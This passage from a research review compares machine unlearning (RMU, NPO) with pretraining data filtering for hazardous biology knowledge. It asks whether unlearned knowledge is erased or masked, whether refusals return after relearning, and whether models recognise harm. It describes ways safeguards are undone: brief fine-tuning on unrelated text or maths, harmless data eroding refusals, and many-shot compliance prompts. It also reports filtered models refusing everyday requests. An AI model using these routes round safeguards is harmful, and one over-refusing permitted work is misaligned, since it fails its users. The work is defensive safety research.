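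RMU fits the first hypothesis well in both Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Much of the accuracy returned after the disruptive component was removed. Linear probes performed near chance, which could suggest erasure, but Deeb and Roger point out that such probes can miss information held in the weights.

It is harder to tell whether NPO erases knowledge or masks it. The NPO model recovered about half to two-thirds of the gap, and less after the correction for clues. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* suggests that NPO may remove knowledge more deeply than RMU does. But NPO also damages general ability more, so some facts could survive in a model that can no longer use them. IDK-AP's small recovery is compatible with either erasure or masking that maths training didn't undo.

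A model's replies don't show whether unlearning erased knowledge or only masked it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applied unlearning to a skill, such as Korean or arithmetic, and then trained a new model with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned one. The new model behaved the same way but relearned the skill substantially more slowly than the model it imitated. Imitating a model's outputs copies how it responds but not the knowledge hidden in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues note that experiments of this kind used models of no more than 500 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

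Each of the three hypotheses could be true whether or not the model recognizes harm. Relearning experiments can distinguish the first hypothesis from the other two, but they can't show whether a signal of danger was present before the model wrote its reply.

### Models that never learned the subject

Models trained on filtered data are a better comparison than chance accuracy, because they show how a model behaves when it learned little of the hazardous knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues made a list of 6,178 terms related to biological threats and flagged any document with at least two of them. Their strongest filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version used a second classifier to keep some flagged documents in the last stage of training. Neither filter caused a noticeable loss of general ability.

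O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on WMDP's biology forget set, the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas they report that several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards added after training. The RMU models recovered most of their accuracy after fine-tuning on a few unrelated texts or some school maths, which is very different from learning the subject for the first time.

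Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a smaller difference with another measure. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters without medical content, which served as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model, but one trained with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

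One reason is that the RMU model started much further behind, with a far higher loss on medical text than the filtered models. Its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while theirs fell gradually. This sudden early improvement suggests stored knowledge more clearly than the total amount of training does. Filtering whole documents also leaves behind medical passages in documents about other subjects, so a model filtered this way still has some medical knowledge before fine-tuning.

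Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and also trained the model at intervals to predict such text badly. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data as a model trained with filtering alone. Even a complete lack of medical knowledge wouldn't explain that difference, so the extra training must have made the subject harder to learn. When an unlearned model relearns slowly, its developer may likewise have made it resistant to training without removing all the knowledge.

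Most filtering results come from small models, though filtering appears to work better in larger ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reviews work on language models of up to 5 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger models.

#### How ignorant models respond

Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered ordinary health questions badly in several ways. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria". Another gave a readable but false answer that listed cancer among the conditions dry lips can indicate. Models trained with token filtering gave far fewer correct answers than an unfiltered model, and their replies were several times less likely to be coherent and relevant.

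Repetitive text can therefore come from ignorance, at least in a small model, so it isn't a reliable sign of hidden knowledge. But RMU's output is often more extreme. Zephyr-7B's "The" followed by line breaks looks less like a weak attempt at an answer, and the model could discuss the subject before unlearning.

The difference is clearer when the prompt contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave their models the abstract of a paper that contained each answer. The filtered models did well, so hazardous vocabulary didn't stop them from using the text. Filtered models with circuit breaking added resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. An RMU model would probably fail too, since the abstract itself should trigger the disruption. A model that lacks the knowledge can still use information it is given, while RMU and circuit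 breaking interfere with how a model processes the subject.

#### What ignorant models detect

Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from others using the models' activations. Probes on models trained on data filtered to remove medical content did only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A model can therefore contain very little knowledge of a subject and still carry a signal that identifies it. This is an example of the second hypothesis, and it makes the outcome described in the third look hard to achieve.

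Within medicine, the filtered models' activations did not separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease nearly as well. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models mainly distinguish material like their training data from material they haven't seen. If so, a filtered model could detect that a request is about an unfamiliar field without detecting whether it asks how to treat an infection or how to make it deadlier.

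The filtered models were also trained to refuse health questions and answer everyday ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of everyday requests. The model trained with medical documents removed refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject without understanding it. It isn't evidence that the model recognizes harm, because the health questions were harmless and the model could refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology might refuse for the same reason.

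We can't tell from the 6.9-billion-parameter models whether this happens with hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave them no separate chat training, so the models didn't reliably refuse dangerous requests. To find out, researchers would need to give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same refusal training, then test each on dangerous and harmless requests about the removed subject.

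### Does refusal return with the knowledge?

No published study appears to have measured refusal rates in the same unlearned model before and after relearning. The course project measured refusal before the maths training but reports only accuracy afterwards. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also measures relearning by accuracy, and its original model, Zephyr-7B, had very little refusal training, so there was little refusal behaviour to recover.

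Fine-tuning that restores hazardous knowledge could plausibly restore refusal too. An RMU version of a well-trained chat model may fail to refuse because its later layers receive distorted activations. If so, removing the distortion should let those layers work again, and the model would regain both its knowledge of viruses and its tendency to decline requests for help with weapons. An attacker who restored the knowledge would then still have to get past the refusals.

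But the same fine-tuning could weaken refusal. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier findings that even harmless training data can undo safeguards in language models. In the Zephyr study, fine-tuning on ten unrelated texts restored 80% of the multiple-choice accuracy lost in the copy trained only to refuse. This doesn't show how often the copy still wrote a refusal, but it does show that very little training can undo much of refusal training's effect on the answers. A chat model with both protections could regain its knowledge and lose its refusals at the same time.

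Even then, the model might recognise the danger, since the harmfulness signal in Zhao and colleagues' chat models persisted after the models were trained to comply. It could regain the facts and answer a request that it represents as harmful. If it refused, that would not show that it had recognised the danger before the fine-tuning.

Removing harmful text in general may have a different effect from removing knowledge of one science. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) filters harmful material from the training data and adds rewritten versions that explain why it is harmful. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from this project. Compared with the unfiltered model, the model trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of compliance.

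O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can prevent a model from learning precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not from acquiring a general willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier researchers proposed that a model may need to see harmful behaviour in training to learn to resist it. If both ideas are right, a model's ability to recognise harm comes from a wide range of text, and removing virology papers should leave most of that ability intact. The evidence is limited to small models and indirect tests, none of which measured harm recognition inside a model that had lost its knowledge of virology.
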